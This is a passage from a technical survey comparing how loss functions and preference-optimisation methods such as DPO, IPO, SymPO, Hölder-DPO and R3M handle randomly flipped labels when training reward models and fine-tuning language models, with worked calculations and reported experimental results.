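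The loss treats a flipped label the same way as a correct label on a hard pair. If the model ranks a correctly labelled pair the wrong way round by a margin of 6, the slope is about 0.0025 under L1 on the probability and nearly 1 under the logistic loss, about 400 times larger. The model may never learn that pair. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this, because it also increases the updates from undecided pairs, which are already 100 times larger. L1 therefore tends to preserve whatever the model learned first, including its early mistakes.

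Ghosh and colleagues noted that training with L1 is slow for this reason. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to average the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss for two classes) with a loss that leaves the model underfit. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) instead constructs a family of symmetric losses between L1 and the "unhinged" loss. For two classes, the unhinged loss is 1 − m, which has the same slope at every margin.

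A loss can give badly contradicted labels almost no influence and still recover the strength of preferences. L2 on the probability does this, as does Christiano and colleagues' correction, whose slope is 0.44 at m = −3 and 0.04 at m = −6. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction has the same target in theory and removes the bias from flips on average. But with ε = 0.05, its slope at m = −3 is 1.01, so a contradicted label has slightly more influence than under the uncorrected logistic loss.

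### Experiments with flipped labels

In an early study, Ghosh and colleagues compared absolute and squared error in neural network classifiers. They flipped training labels at random and tested on clean ones. The table shows accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on IMDb film reviews, which the network classified as positive or negative.

| Loss | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 60% wrong | IMDb, clean | IMDb, 30% wrong |
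|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 99.2% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 73.5% |
| L2 | 99.2% | 97.7% | 88.2% | 65.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 58.9% | 88.1% | 64.7% |

They concluded that L2 is more robust than cross-entropy and less robust than L1. That ranking fits the MNIST results, where L2 nearly matches L1, but on IMDb L2 is hardly better than cross-entropy. IMDb is more like preference data because both have only two classes. When 60% of MNIST labels are wrong, the correct digit still has 40% of the labels and each wrong digit has fewer than 7%, because the errors are spread over nine digits. With two classes, all the errors fall on the same wrong answer, so it has 30% of the labels when 30% are wrong.

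Charoenphakdee and colleagues ran a test closer to reward modelling. Their network scored each example, and they applied the loss to the difference between the scores of an example labelled positive and one labelled negative. They used 500 examples with each label, and 35% of the positive labels and 45% of the negative labels were wrong. They reported AUC, the probability that a true positive scores higher than a true negative, as a percentage. They included the "Savage" loss, which is L2 on the probability with m equal to twice the score difference.

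| Dataset | L1 on the probability | L2 on the probability | Logistic | L2 on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 86.0 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 73.6 |
| waveform | 90.9 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| twonorm | 98.0 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 77.3 |
| mushroom | 97.8 | 88.1 | 89.0 | 77.8 |

On clean labels, the losses did about equally well. Under corruption, L1 on the probability was best on all four datasets by at least 5.9 points, and L2 on the margin was worst. L2 on the probability is bounded and the logistic loss isn't, yet it did no better than the logistic loss on three of the four datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that a loss needs to be symmetric as well as bounded. But the noise differs from that in preference data. Each wrong label affects every pair that contains the example, and nearly half of the pairs have no right answer because both examples come from the same true class.

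Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses on comparisons between pairs of MNIST images instead of responses. Each image's reward was its digit, and the Bradley–Terry model generated the preferences. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs with flipped labels and measured how often it gave the larger digit a higher score. The ramp loss is a symmetric loss similar to L1 on the probability, but with a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve. Results are averages over five runs.

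| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (L1 on the probability) | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |

Even the data in the first column contain errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the smaller digit wins 27% of the time when the digits differ by 1, and about 9% across all pairs. This may be why the sigmoid and ramp losses do slightly better than the logistic loss before any flips.

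The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is perfectly symmetric but does badly on clean labels, probably because Nishimori and colleagues limit the scores to between −20 and 20. Its average is linear in each image's score, so the best score is always at one end of the range. Digits 5 to 9 win more often than they lose, so their scores go to 20, while the scores of digits 0 to 4 go to −20. The model can then separate 25 of the 45 pairs of digits and has to guess on the other 20, which gives an expected accuracy of 77.8%, close to the measured 77.7%. Their ranking theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the model can reach the lowest possible loss, which the limit on scores prevents.

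The sigmoid loss also drops by more than 20 points when 40% of the labels are flipped, even though flips don't change its ideal minimiser. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 comparisons at that flip rate are worth about as much as 400 clean ones.

Symmetry alone doesn't explain why the sigmoid loss beats the logistic loss here. The theory concerns the average loss over unlimited data, but a network can memorise a fixed training set under either loss, as it can with ratings. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* cites a 2017 study which found that deep networks can easily fit random labels. The slopes of the two losses better explain the difference. Under the logistic loss, flipped pairs keep affecting training strongly until the network has memorised them, while under the sigmoid loss their effect fades once the network has learned the general pattern.

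If that is right, L1 delays memorisation but doesn't prevent it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where AUC also fell during training with the sigmoid loss, though more slowly than with the non-symmetric losses. If L1 only delays memorisation, stopping earlier might help the logistic loss more than the sigmoid loss. Nishimori and colleagues trained with every loss for 100 passes through the data at the same learning rate, so part of the gap at 40% flips could come from the length of training.

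They list (m − 1)² among the possible losses but tested neither it nor L2 applied to the probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues provide more direct evidence on L1 against L2 for pairs, but they used small networks trained on 1,000 examples.

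## Direct fine-tuning of language models on noisy comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model that developers could check for the effects of flipped labels. Its margin is m = βh, where

h = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

An h of 3 means training has multiplied the odds of the recorded winner against the loser by e³, or about 20. Every pair starts at h = 0 because training begins from a copy of π₀.

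DPO's main alternatives keep h and change the loss. Several of them are versions of absolute or squared error, and even the logistic loss is close to squared error at the start of training. For margins between about −1 and 1, it nearly equals

(m − 2)²/8 + 0.19,

which is squared error with a target margin of 2. Over the same range, L1 on the probability (the sigmoid loss) is close to the straight line ½ − m/4. A straight line gives every label the same pull, as absolute error does. DPO therefore starts out like L2 on the margin and the sigmoid loss like L1.

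### Squared error on the log-ratio

IPO (identity preference optimization) minimises (h − c)², where c = 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the target c is 5. Suppose a share p of judges prefer response A to response B, and let h be positive when the model has moved towards A. A label for B reverses the sign of h, so the expected loss is

p(h − c)² + (1 − p)(h + c)².

The expected IPO loss is lowest at h = c(2p − 1), which is 3.0 for p = 0.8 and c = 5. For a unanimous preference (p = 1), the minimum is at h = 5, whereas the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite h. This matters because most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label and so look unanimous. Chowdhury and colleagues say IPO may also have an advantage because it doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

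Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 − 2ε, so the ideal h becomes c(1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). If the ideal h is 3.0 with clean labels, a 20% flip rate lowers it to 1.8, and training then multiplies the odds by about 6 instead of 20.

For any model, IPO's expected loss with flipped labels equals, up to a constant, its loss on clean labels with β replaced by β/(1 − 2ε). If β is 0.1, flipping 20% of the labels therefore has the same effect on the ideal result as raising β to 0.17, and flipping 40% has the same effect as raising it to 0.5. The trained model stays too close to the starting model, but with enough data it doesn't learn wrong preferences.

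With absolute error, |h − c|, the expected loss for h between −c and c is the straight line c − (2p − 1)h, which is lowest at h = c whenever p is above one half. For β = 0.1, the ideal h is 5 whether the labels are clean or 20% of them are flipped, but it is also 5 for a response that only 51% of judges prefer.

No well-known method uses exactly this loss, but SLiC comes close. It includes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which equals |m − 1| until the margin reaches 1 and is zero after that. The hinge loss's ideal h is 1/β, or 10, for any pair on which judges disagree, however close the vote.

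### Corrections that use the flip rate

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as only probably right. If ℓ is the logistic loss, it minimises

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

For a single label, the conservative DPO loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and training pushes larger margins back down. This stops a network from becoming increasingly confident about a label it has memorised. But it doesn't correct for flipped labels, which already move the recorded probabilities towards 0.5. Conservative DPO moves them further in the same direction. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.68 and the conservative DPO target is 0.61.

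Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second term instead of adding it and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. As the previous section explained, its average over random flips equals the clean loss. The sizes of the pull on a label are easy to compare:

- DPO: σ(−m)
- Conservative DPO: σ(−m) − ε
- Robust DPO: σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Suppose all honest judges agree on a group of similar pairs, the model ranks them correctly by a margin of 3, and 20% of the labels are flipped. Under DPO, each correct label pulls the margin up by 0.05 and each flipped label pulls it down by 0.95, for an average of −0.15. Under conservative DPO, the average is −0.27. Robust DPO corrects the average by making both pulls stronger than in DPO, to 0.38 up for each correct label and 1.29 down for each flipped one. The average is then +0.05, the same as for DPO on clean labels.

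The correction makes the loss noisier. Random flips give the DPO loss on a pair a variance of ε(1 − ε)m², and the correction divides this by (1 − 2ε)². For m = 3 and 40% flips, the variance rises from 2.2 to 54. The standard deviation is then 7.3, while the clean loss on such a pair is 0.05. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε, which doesn't affect the minimiser. But leaving it out also shrinks the difference in average loss between a good model and a bad one, so it doesn't make the two easier to tell apart.

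Their error bound shows how much data this noise costs. It applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from the normalising constant. If the n comparisons vary in every feature, the error in the policy's weights is at most of the order of

√(d/n) / (γβ(1 − 2ε)).

Here γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin the policies can produce. It is 0.25 when margins stay near zero and 0.018 when they can reach 4. The shortfall in true reward is of the same order, times a factor that is larger when the starting model rarely produces some kinds of response. Robust DPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to match DPO on clean labels, the same factor as for L1 on the probability. For neural networks, the bound has another term that doesn't go to zero as the data grow.

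Robust DPO also becomes more like absolute error as ε rises. At 40% flips, the size of its gradient is 2.05 at m = 3 and 2.95 at m = −3, so the loss is almost a straight line. Unlike |h − c|, which is smallest at h = c, this loss keeps falling as m increases.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest applying their correction to IPO as well. The corrected loss is still squared error, but the target rises from c to c/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the target becomes 8.3 and the ideal h for p = 0.8 returns to 3.0. Unlike robust DPO, the corrected IPO loss has a minimum for each individual label.

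### IPO under injected flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested uncorrected IPO on a film-review task. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue reviews from the first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which is close to 1 for a positive review. For each opening, they generated four reviews, formed all six pairs, and kept the pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped.

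The classifier always ranks a pair the same way, so p is 1 and the ideal margin under each loss is easy to work out. The table sets it beside the average reward after 1,000 training steps. (The figure for conservative DPO assumes that it used the true flip rate.)

| Loss | Ideal margin with 40% flips | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
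| SLiC | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | unlimited | 0.99 |

SLiC, whose loss is the closest to absolute error, did better than IPO, which uses squared error. The reported standard deviations, 0.29 for SLiC and 0.38 for IPO, measure variation between individual reviews, not between training runs. They would be about this size if every review scored either 0 or 1, and 10% of the reviews from SLiC's model and 18% from IPO's were negative.

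The rewards rise almost in step with the ideal margins, which suggests that they reflect how far each loss moves the model from its starting point rather than robustness to noise. In this task, moving further in the right direction always helps, and the score doesn't penalize drift. Flipping 40% of the labels affects IPO like a fivefold increase in β, so IPO with a smaller β might have done as well as SLiC. Training was also unstable, with DPO's average reward going from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600.

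Chowdhury and colleagues didn't train with the absolute error |h − c|, and the later experiments on SymPO and Hölder-DPO didn't use it either, so none of this work directly compares absolute error with squared error.

They also ran full RLHF on the same task, with a separate reward model. The average reward was 0.78 when they trained the reward model with the logistic loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss. The conservative loss helped here even though it shrinks the margins, so ideal margins can't be the whole explanation.

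The Anthropic-HH experiment added no label flips. With GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. Robust DPO had an advantage that DPO didn't, because its ε = 0.1 was chosen from four values by checking its accuracy on part of the test set.

### Replacing the logistic loss

ROPO, a method from 2024, doesn't need to know ε. It filters out suspicious pairs, uses rejection sampling, and trains with a mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses, which Nishimori and colleagues give as

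[4α/(1 + α)²] · [ℓ(m) + ασ(−m)],  with α = 14.

The factor in front makes the steepest slope of the loss exactly 1. The slope is 0.39 at m = −3 and 0.17 at m = 3, so it is 2.3 times as steep for a contradicted label as for a confirmed one. This ratio is 20 under DPO and 1 under the sigmoid loss alone. Because of the logistic part, the slope for a badly contradicted label levels off at about 0.25 instead of falling to zero.

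Nishimori and colleagues propose SymPO (symmetric preference optimization), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric loss on the same margin. They tested the sigmoid and ramp losses. The ramp loss is flat for margins above 1 or below −1, so with β = 0.1 a pair contributes no gradient once h is above 10 or below −10.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and, separately, 20,000 from UltraFeedback. Before the preference training, they trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. Each stage was a single pass through the data, with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every loss. They used only ROPO's loss, without its filtering or rejection sampling. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's answers to 1,024 test prompts were more helpful than reference answers. The table gives the percentage of wins, with standard deviations over ten seeds.

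| Loss | Anthropic-HH, no flips | Anthropic-HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 ± 1.4 | 79.6 ± 1.1 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 55.5 ± 1.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 60.2 ± 1.5 | 54.4 ± 1.1 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 60.4 ± 1.4 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 ± 0.8 | 81.2 ± 1.4 | 62.9 ± 1.9 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
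| Ramp | 85.5 ± 1.1 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 61.2 ± 1.3 | 59.5 ± 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 63.3 ± 1.0 | 60.7 ± 1.3 |

With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 points on Anthropic-HH and by 5.2 on UltraFeedback. These gaps are averages over ten seeds and are too large to be chance variation in the sampled answers. But the seeds vary only the answers a trained model generates, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

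Much of the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO was there before any labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback it was 3.0 points ahead with no flips. With 40% of labels flipped, it fell by 2.6 points and DPO fell by 4.8, a difference of 2.2. On Anthropic-HH the drops were 3.7 and 4.9 points, a difference of 1.2. The initial lead could come from errors already in the data, but it could equally come from a β and a learning rate that suit one loss better than another. The ramp loss, which is just as symmetric as the sigmoid loss, was no better than DPO on Anthropic-HH at 40% flips.

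Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. A shortage of data probably explains part of this, since 20,000 pairs with 40% flips are worth about 800 clean ones, but the same shortage applies to the sigmoid loss. The robust DPO loss at this flip rate and the sigmoid loss are both almost linear near m = 0, so they should behave alike early in training.

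The robust DPO baseline may also contain an error. The appendix of the SymPO paper prints its second term with the wrong sign, which would turn robust DPO into conservative DPO multiplied by a constant. This may be only a misprint, since the same list also prints conservative DPO with its two weights swapped. With no flips, code with that swap would have trained the model to prefer the rejected responses, which is very unlikely given the win rate of 84.3%.

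### Ranking and size

As the previous section explained, a correct ranking is enough for the policy to improve on the starting model. For DPO-style training, the proof that Nishimori and colleagues give is short. Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of response y. Under the starting model, w averages 1, so

(average true reward under π) − (average true reward under π₀) = Cov(r, w),

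where the covariance is also under the starting model. If responses with higher true rewards always have higher values of w, the covariance is positive and the average reward has gone up. The size of w doesn't matter for this conclusion.

It does matter for the goal of RLHF and DPO, which is to maximize reward minus β times the divergence from π₀. Suppose the starting model gives three responses equal probability, their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. Before training, the average reward is 1 and there is no penalty. The best policy gives the responses probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Its average reward is 1.58 and its penalty is 0.27, which leaves 1.31.

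Learned rewards of 20, 10 and 0 also rank the responses correctly. Their optimal policy nearly always chooses the first response, which raises the average true reward from 1 to 2.00. But the penalty is 1.10, which leaves 0.90, less than the starting model's 1. Learned rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 have the same ranking, but they raise the average true reward only from 1 to 1.007. A correct ranking therefore guarantees some improvement in true reward, but the improvement can be tiny, and the policy can drift so far from the starting model that the penalty exceeds the gain.

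Each loss sets this size differently. The table shows the ideal h for a single pair with p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, with clean labels and with 20% of labels flipped. Conservative and robust DPO use the true flip rate.

| Loss | Clean labels | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, (h − c)² | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Absolute error, \|h − c\| | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SLiC | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 13.9 | 4.4 |
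| Robust DPO | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| ROPO's loss | 38.1 | 28.3 |
| Sigmoid | unlimited | unlimited |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = 0.8 corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.39, and the best trade-off between reward and divergence has h = 1.39/β = 13.9. Only robust DPO still has that value as its target after the flips. IPO's 3.0 on clean labels is correct for its own objective, which is the probability of winning a comparison minus the same divergence penalty. That probability can't exceed 1, however large the reward.

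Under the sigmoid loss, β only determines how large h must be before a pair has little influence on training. It no longer sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, the learning rate and the length of training limit that drift.

### Hölder-DPO

A more recent method extends the idea of ignoring contradicted labels. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) call a loss robust only if it is redescending, meaning that a flipped label's influence falls to zero as the model disagrees with it more and more. They prove that the influence of flips on the trained model is proportional to the average gradient of the loss on the flipped pairs, so robustness depends on how the loss's slope behaves as m goes to −∞.

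The slope approaches 1 for DPO, 1 − ε for conservative DPO, and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for robust DPO, which is 1.33 at ε = 0.2. It grows without limit for IPO. Dr. DPO, which a later section covers, has the same limit as DPO apart from a constant. None of the five losses is redescending.

From this, Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that no existing alignment method has the property. That goes further than their theorem, which doesn't cover the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss passes the same test, since it is redescending, as the previous section showed. (The formal argument also requires the loss to curve upwards at its minimum. With a separate margin for every pair, the sigmoid loss has no such minimum, because its ideal margin is infinite.)

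Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, comes from a robust alternative to the usual measure of distance between two distributions. For a pair with margin m, it is

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ),

where γ controls how quickly the loss discounts contradicted labels. At γ = 1 this is (1 − σ(m))² − 1, which is simply L2 on the probability shifted down by 1. At γ = 2, the value that Fujisawa and colleagues use by default, it is 2q³ − 3q² with q = σ(m). The values of this expression at q and at 1 − q always add up to −1, so the default version of Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss, like the sigmoid loss in SymPO. Its slope is six times the square of the sigmoid loss's slope, which means that the pull fades faster once the model has taken a side.

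Fujisawa and colleagues describe the trained model as an approximation to the clean data distribution. But with unlimited data and uniform flips, γ = 1 recovers the preference probability with flips included, and γ = 2 recovers only which response the majority prefers. The description fits if honest judges always agree. Their theory assumes nearly this, since it requires a correctly trained model to give flipped labels almost no probability, which can't be true of pairs that honest judges find hard to separate.

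They tested different values of γ on the same film-review task, again with 40% of the labels flipped. Precision is the share of labels flagged as wrong that had been flipped. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated ε | Precision | Share of flipped labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.25 | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.24 | 93% | 55% |
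| 4 | 0.945 | 0.31 | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.41 | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.44 | 79% | 86% |

The first two rows compare squared error on the probability with a symmetric loss, using the same language model and data. Training with the symmetric loss led to a higher reward and much better separation of flipped labels from correct ones. This is useful evidence for the main question, although the loss at γ = 2 isn't L1 and the table gives no spreads.

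When γ is above 2, a label that the model already agrees with influences training more than one that contradicts it. At γ = 6 and a margin of 3, its influence is about 160,000 times as large. This weighting worked well here, where a classifier had chosen the preferred response in every pair and close calls had been removed. On messier data, it could lock in whatever the model learned first.

At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO earned higher rewards than DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. This is hard to reconcile with Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO score of 0.99 with 40% flips on what looks like the same task. One difference is that Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, while Chowdhury and colleagues trained for 1.6 (1,000 steps of 16 pairs each). Longer training gives robust DPO more time to memorise flipped pairs, but nobody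 has checked whether this explains the conflicting results.

Fujisawa and colleagues also tested larger models on OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages. They flipped 40% of the training labels and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

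Robust DPO again failed to beat DPO, so a coding error is less likely to explain its poor result in the SymPO experiment. Hölder-DPO beat DPO by about 5 points on both models, similar to the sigmoid loss's lead on UltraFeedback.

### Mislabels in Anthropic-HH

Hölder-DPO also estimates ε without any clean data. After training, it computes σ(m) for every recorded label and estimates the share of correct labels as

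mean(σ) · mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the average probability is exactly 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of flipped labels. The method uses this average to estimate how many labels were flipped, then flags that many of the labels with the lowest σ(m). Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic-HH, and report that the estimates and the flags were almost perfect.

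On real data, though, the formula treats any variation in the model's confidence as corruption, because it gives 1 only if σ(m) is the same for every label. Suppose no label is wrong, and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.6 in half of the pairs and 0.9 in the other half. With γ = 2, the estimated contamination is 7%.

With no added flips, the estimate for Anthropic-HH was about 25%. That is close to the share of pairs in which at most three of the eight reward models used by Yeh and colleagues agreed with the human label, and many of those cases were matters of opinion or of differing criteria. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats minority opinions as noise. Among the flagged pairs they read, they found many prompts that a chatbot should refuse, and often both responses gave the information anyway. A label on such a pair is more uninformative than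 wrong, since neither response is acceptable.

Removing the flagged pairs still raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, for every loss Fujisawa and colleagues used to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model Phi-2. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the remaining pairs both did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset.

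## Estimating which labels are corrupted

Hölder-DPO flags suspicious labels after training. Other methods estimate the error in every label during training by giving each label its own parameter. The parameter is either a shift, which accounts for part of the gap between the label and the model's prediction, or a weight for how much to trust the label. In these methods, L1 is a penalty on the shifts rather than the loss on the labels, which stays squared or logistic.

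### L1 as a penalty instead of a loss

As explained in the section on reward functions, Huber regression is equivalent to least squares with an L1-penalised correction for each rating. Suppose the penalty is k = 1 per unit of correction and the gap between the rating and the prediction is 5. Increasing the correction reduces the squared-error term faster than it raises the penalty as long as the remaining gap is above 1, so the best correction is 4. The remaining gap of 1 adds half its square, giving a total loss of 4 + ½ = 4.5, which is also the Huber loss for a gap of 5.

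L1 regression is the extreme case, where the corrections must account for every gap y − r in full. Minimising their total size is then the same as minimising Σ|y − r|.

A squared penalty of ½kθ² on a correction θ corrects every rating by 1/(1 + k) times its gap. The resulting loss is squared error multiplied by a constant, so the corrections do not change the fit. A fixed penalty for any correction gives squared error capped at a maximum, so a gross error stops influencing the fit. The L1 penalty lies between the two. With k = 1, it corrects a rating that is 100 too high by 99, and the remaining 1 still biases the prediction upward.

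### R3M

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the same device to comparisons. Their method, R3M, adds a shift δ to the margin of each pair and minimises

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

A positive shift makes the recorded choice more probable than the reward model alone implies. Raising δ lowers the first term at the rate σ(−(m + δ)) and raises the penalty at the rate λ, so the best shift is where the two rates are equal:

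δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − m).

With this shift substituted into the loss, R3M applies the ordinary logistic loss to pairs whose margin m is above log(1/λ − 1). Below that threshold, the shift makes up the difference, and the loss is a straight line with slope of magnitude λ. The gradient with respect to m therefore has magnitude equal to the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. R3M limits the gradient of the logistic loss as Huber loss limits that of squared error, though the logistic loss already limited it to 1.

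The table shows the effect of λ. The last column gives the ideal margin for a preference on which all honest judges agree, when 20% of the labels are flipped.

| λ | Threshold | Pull at m = −3 | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shifts | none | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| 0.75 | −1.10 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 3.66 |

A small λ resists flipped labels better, but it would raise the margin for a genuine 80/20 split in preferences from 1.39 to 3.66. This is the same trade-off as with L1 on the probability. R3M's loss is still convex and is covered by Long and Servedio's result, so even rare flips can reduce a linear model to random guessing on some datasets.

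For each pair, the algorithm computes the current margin, sets the shift by the formula, and takes a gradient step on the reward model with the shift held fixed. It can then discard the shift, because the formula gives a new one the next time the pair comes up. The DPO version uses DPO's margin in the same formula.

### R3M's guarantee and experiments

The theorem that Bukharin and colleagues prove concerns a table of K prompt–response combinations, each with its own bounded reward. If s of the n labels are corrupted, the average squared error in the margins is at most of the order of

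(s + K)/n.

The error vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n. For example, s could be 100 for 10,000 pairs and 1,000 for a million. If a constant 10% of labels are wrong, the bound never shrinks. The constants in the theorem keep it above 25, so a typical margin could be off by 5.

The theorem also sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss that averages over n pairs, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. A label's pull is always below 1, so any nonzero shift would add more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss. Every estimated shift is therefore zero, and the estimator is the ordinary logistic fit with bounded rewards. So the theorem can't show that R3M improves on the logistic loss or identifies any corrupted labels.

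The experiments use smaller penalties. In three simulated robot tasks, with three kinds of label noise at three levels each, R3M had a higher average return than the logistic loss in 26 of 27 cases. A return of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. When the noise was concentrated on close calls, the return was 0.67 with the logistic loss and 0.85 with R3M on one task, and 0.41 and 0.65 on another. When the clearest 25% of pairs in each batch had reversed labels, both methods largely failed, with returns of 0.08 to 0.21 for the logistic loss and 0.16 to 0.26 for R3M. The comparison favours R3M somewhat, because the researchers chose the settings with the best returns and tried nine values of λ, a setting the logistic loss doesn't have.

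The language-model experiments used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on dialogue (Anthropic-HH) and on summaries of Reddit posts, without any added label flips. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the answers after fine-tuning with those of the starting model.

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| SLiC | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| DPO after filtering | 55.1% | 62.6% |
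| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Each figure comes from 800 prompts, so its standard error is about 1.7 points, and R3M's lead of just over 4 points over DPO is at most suggestive. For the summaries, the researchers chose λ from 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, which barely change the loss. At λ = 0.75, a contradicted label at m = −3 still affects the gradient 16 times as much as a confirmed one at m = 3, compared with 20 times under DPO.

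R3M gave a positive shift to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, and Claude's choices matched the recorded labels less often on those pairs. Hölder-DPO's estimate for Anthropic-HH was about 25%. R3M's figure is the share of pairs whose recorded choice has a probability below 1 − λ, so it depends on λ and on how long the model trained, which makes the gap less surprising.

### How much one label can reveal

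No method can identify flips reliably when preferences are weak. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, work out the limit for someone who knows the true margin d of a pair and sees one label. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts d. This rule fails whenever the annotator's honest choice was the less likely one. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, the probability of error is

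1/(1 + e^|d|).

That is 50% at d = 0, 12% at d = 2 and 0.7% at d = 5. A better model or more pairs can't reduce it, because the calculation already assumes d is known.

Flips are usually rarer than unflipped labels, so a label that contradicts the true preference is weaker evidence of a flip. With 10% flips and d = 2, such a label is a flip only 45% of the time. In the other 55% of cases, an honest annotator preferred the worse response. At d = 5, 94% of contradicting labels are flips.

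Correctly sorting all n labels into corrupted and clean requires margins of about log n. For 20,000 pairs, that is a margin of 9.9, at which an honest annotator would pick the worse response about once in 20,000 times. If a fixed share of pairs have margins below a fixed limit, the chance of sorting every label correctly goes to zero as the dataset grows.

### Reliability weights

The method that Luo and colleagues propose, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the recorded choice to

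wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

A weight of w = 1 gives DPO, a weight of ½ makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 treats the label as reversed. Setting every weight to 0.95 gives the correction that Christiano and colleagues used for the Atari games. When margins are small, a label's effect on the gradient is proportional to 2w − 1, so lowering w from 1 to 0.75 halves that effect.

Without a penalty, the model could set w to 0 for every label it disagrees with. RW-DPO therefore puts a penalty on u = −log w, which is zero for a fully trusted label. An L1 penalty, λu, would make a complete reversal infinitely expensive. RW-DPO uses the minimax concave penalty instead:

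λu − u²/(2a)  if u ≤ aλ,  and  aλ²/2 otherwise.

This penalty starts with the same slope as L1, which keeps most weights at exactly 1, and then flattens, so the penalty for a reversal is finite. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 result by She and Owen that, in regression with one shift per observation, a flattening penalty preserves a consistency property that an L1 penalty does not.

Training has four steps:

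1. Fit the model with ordinary DPO.
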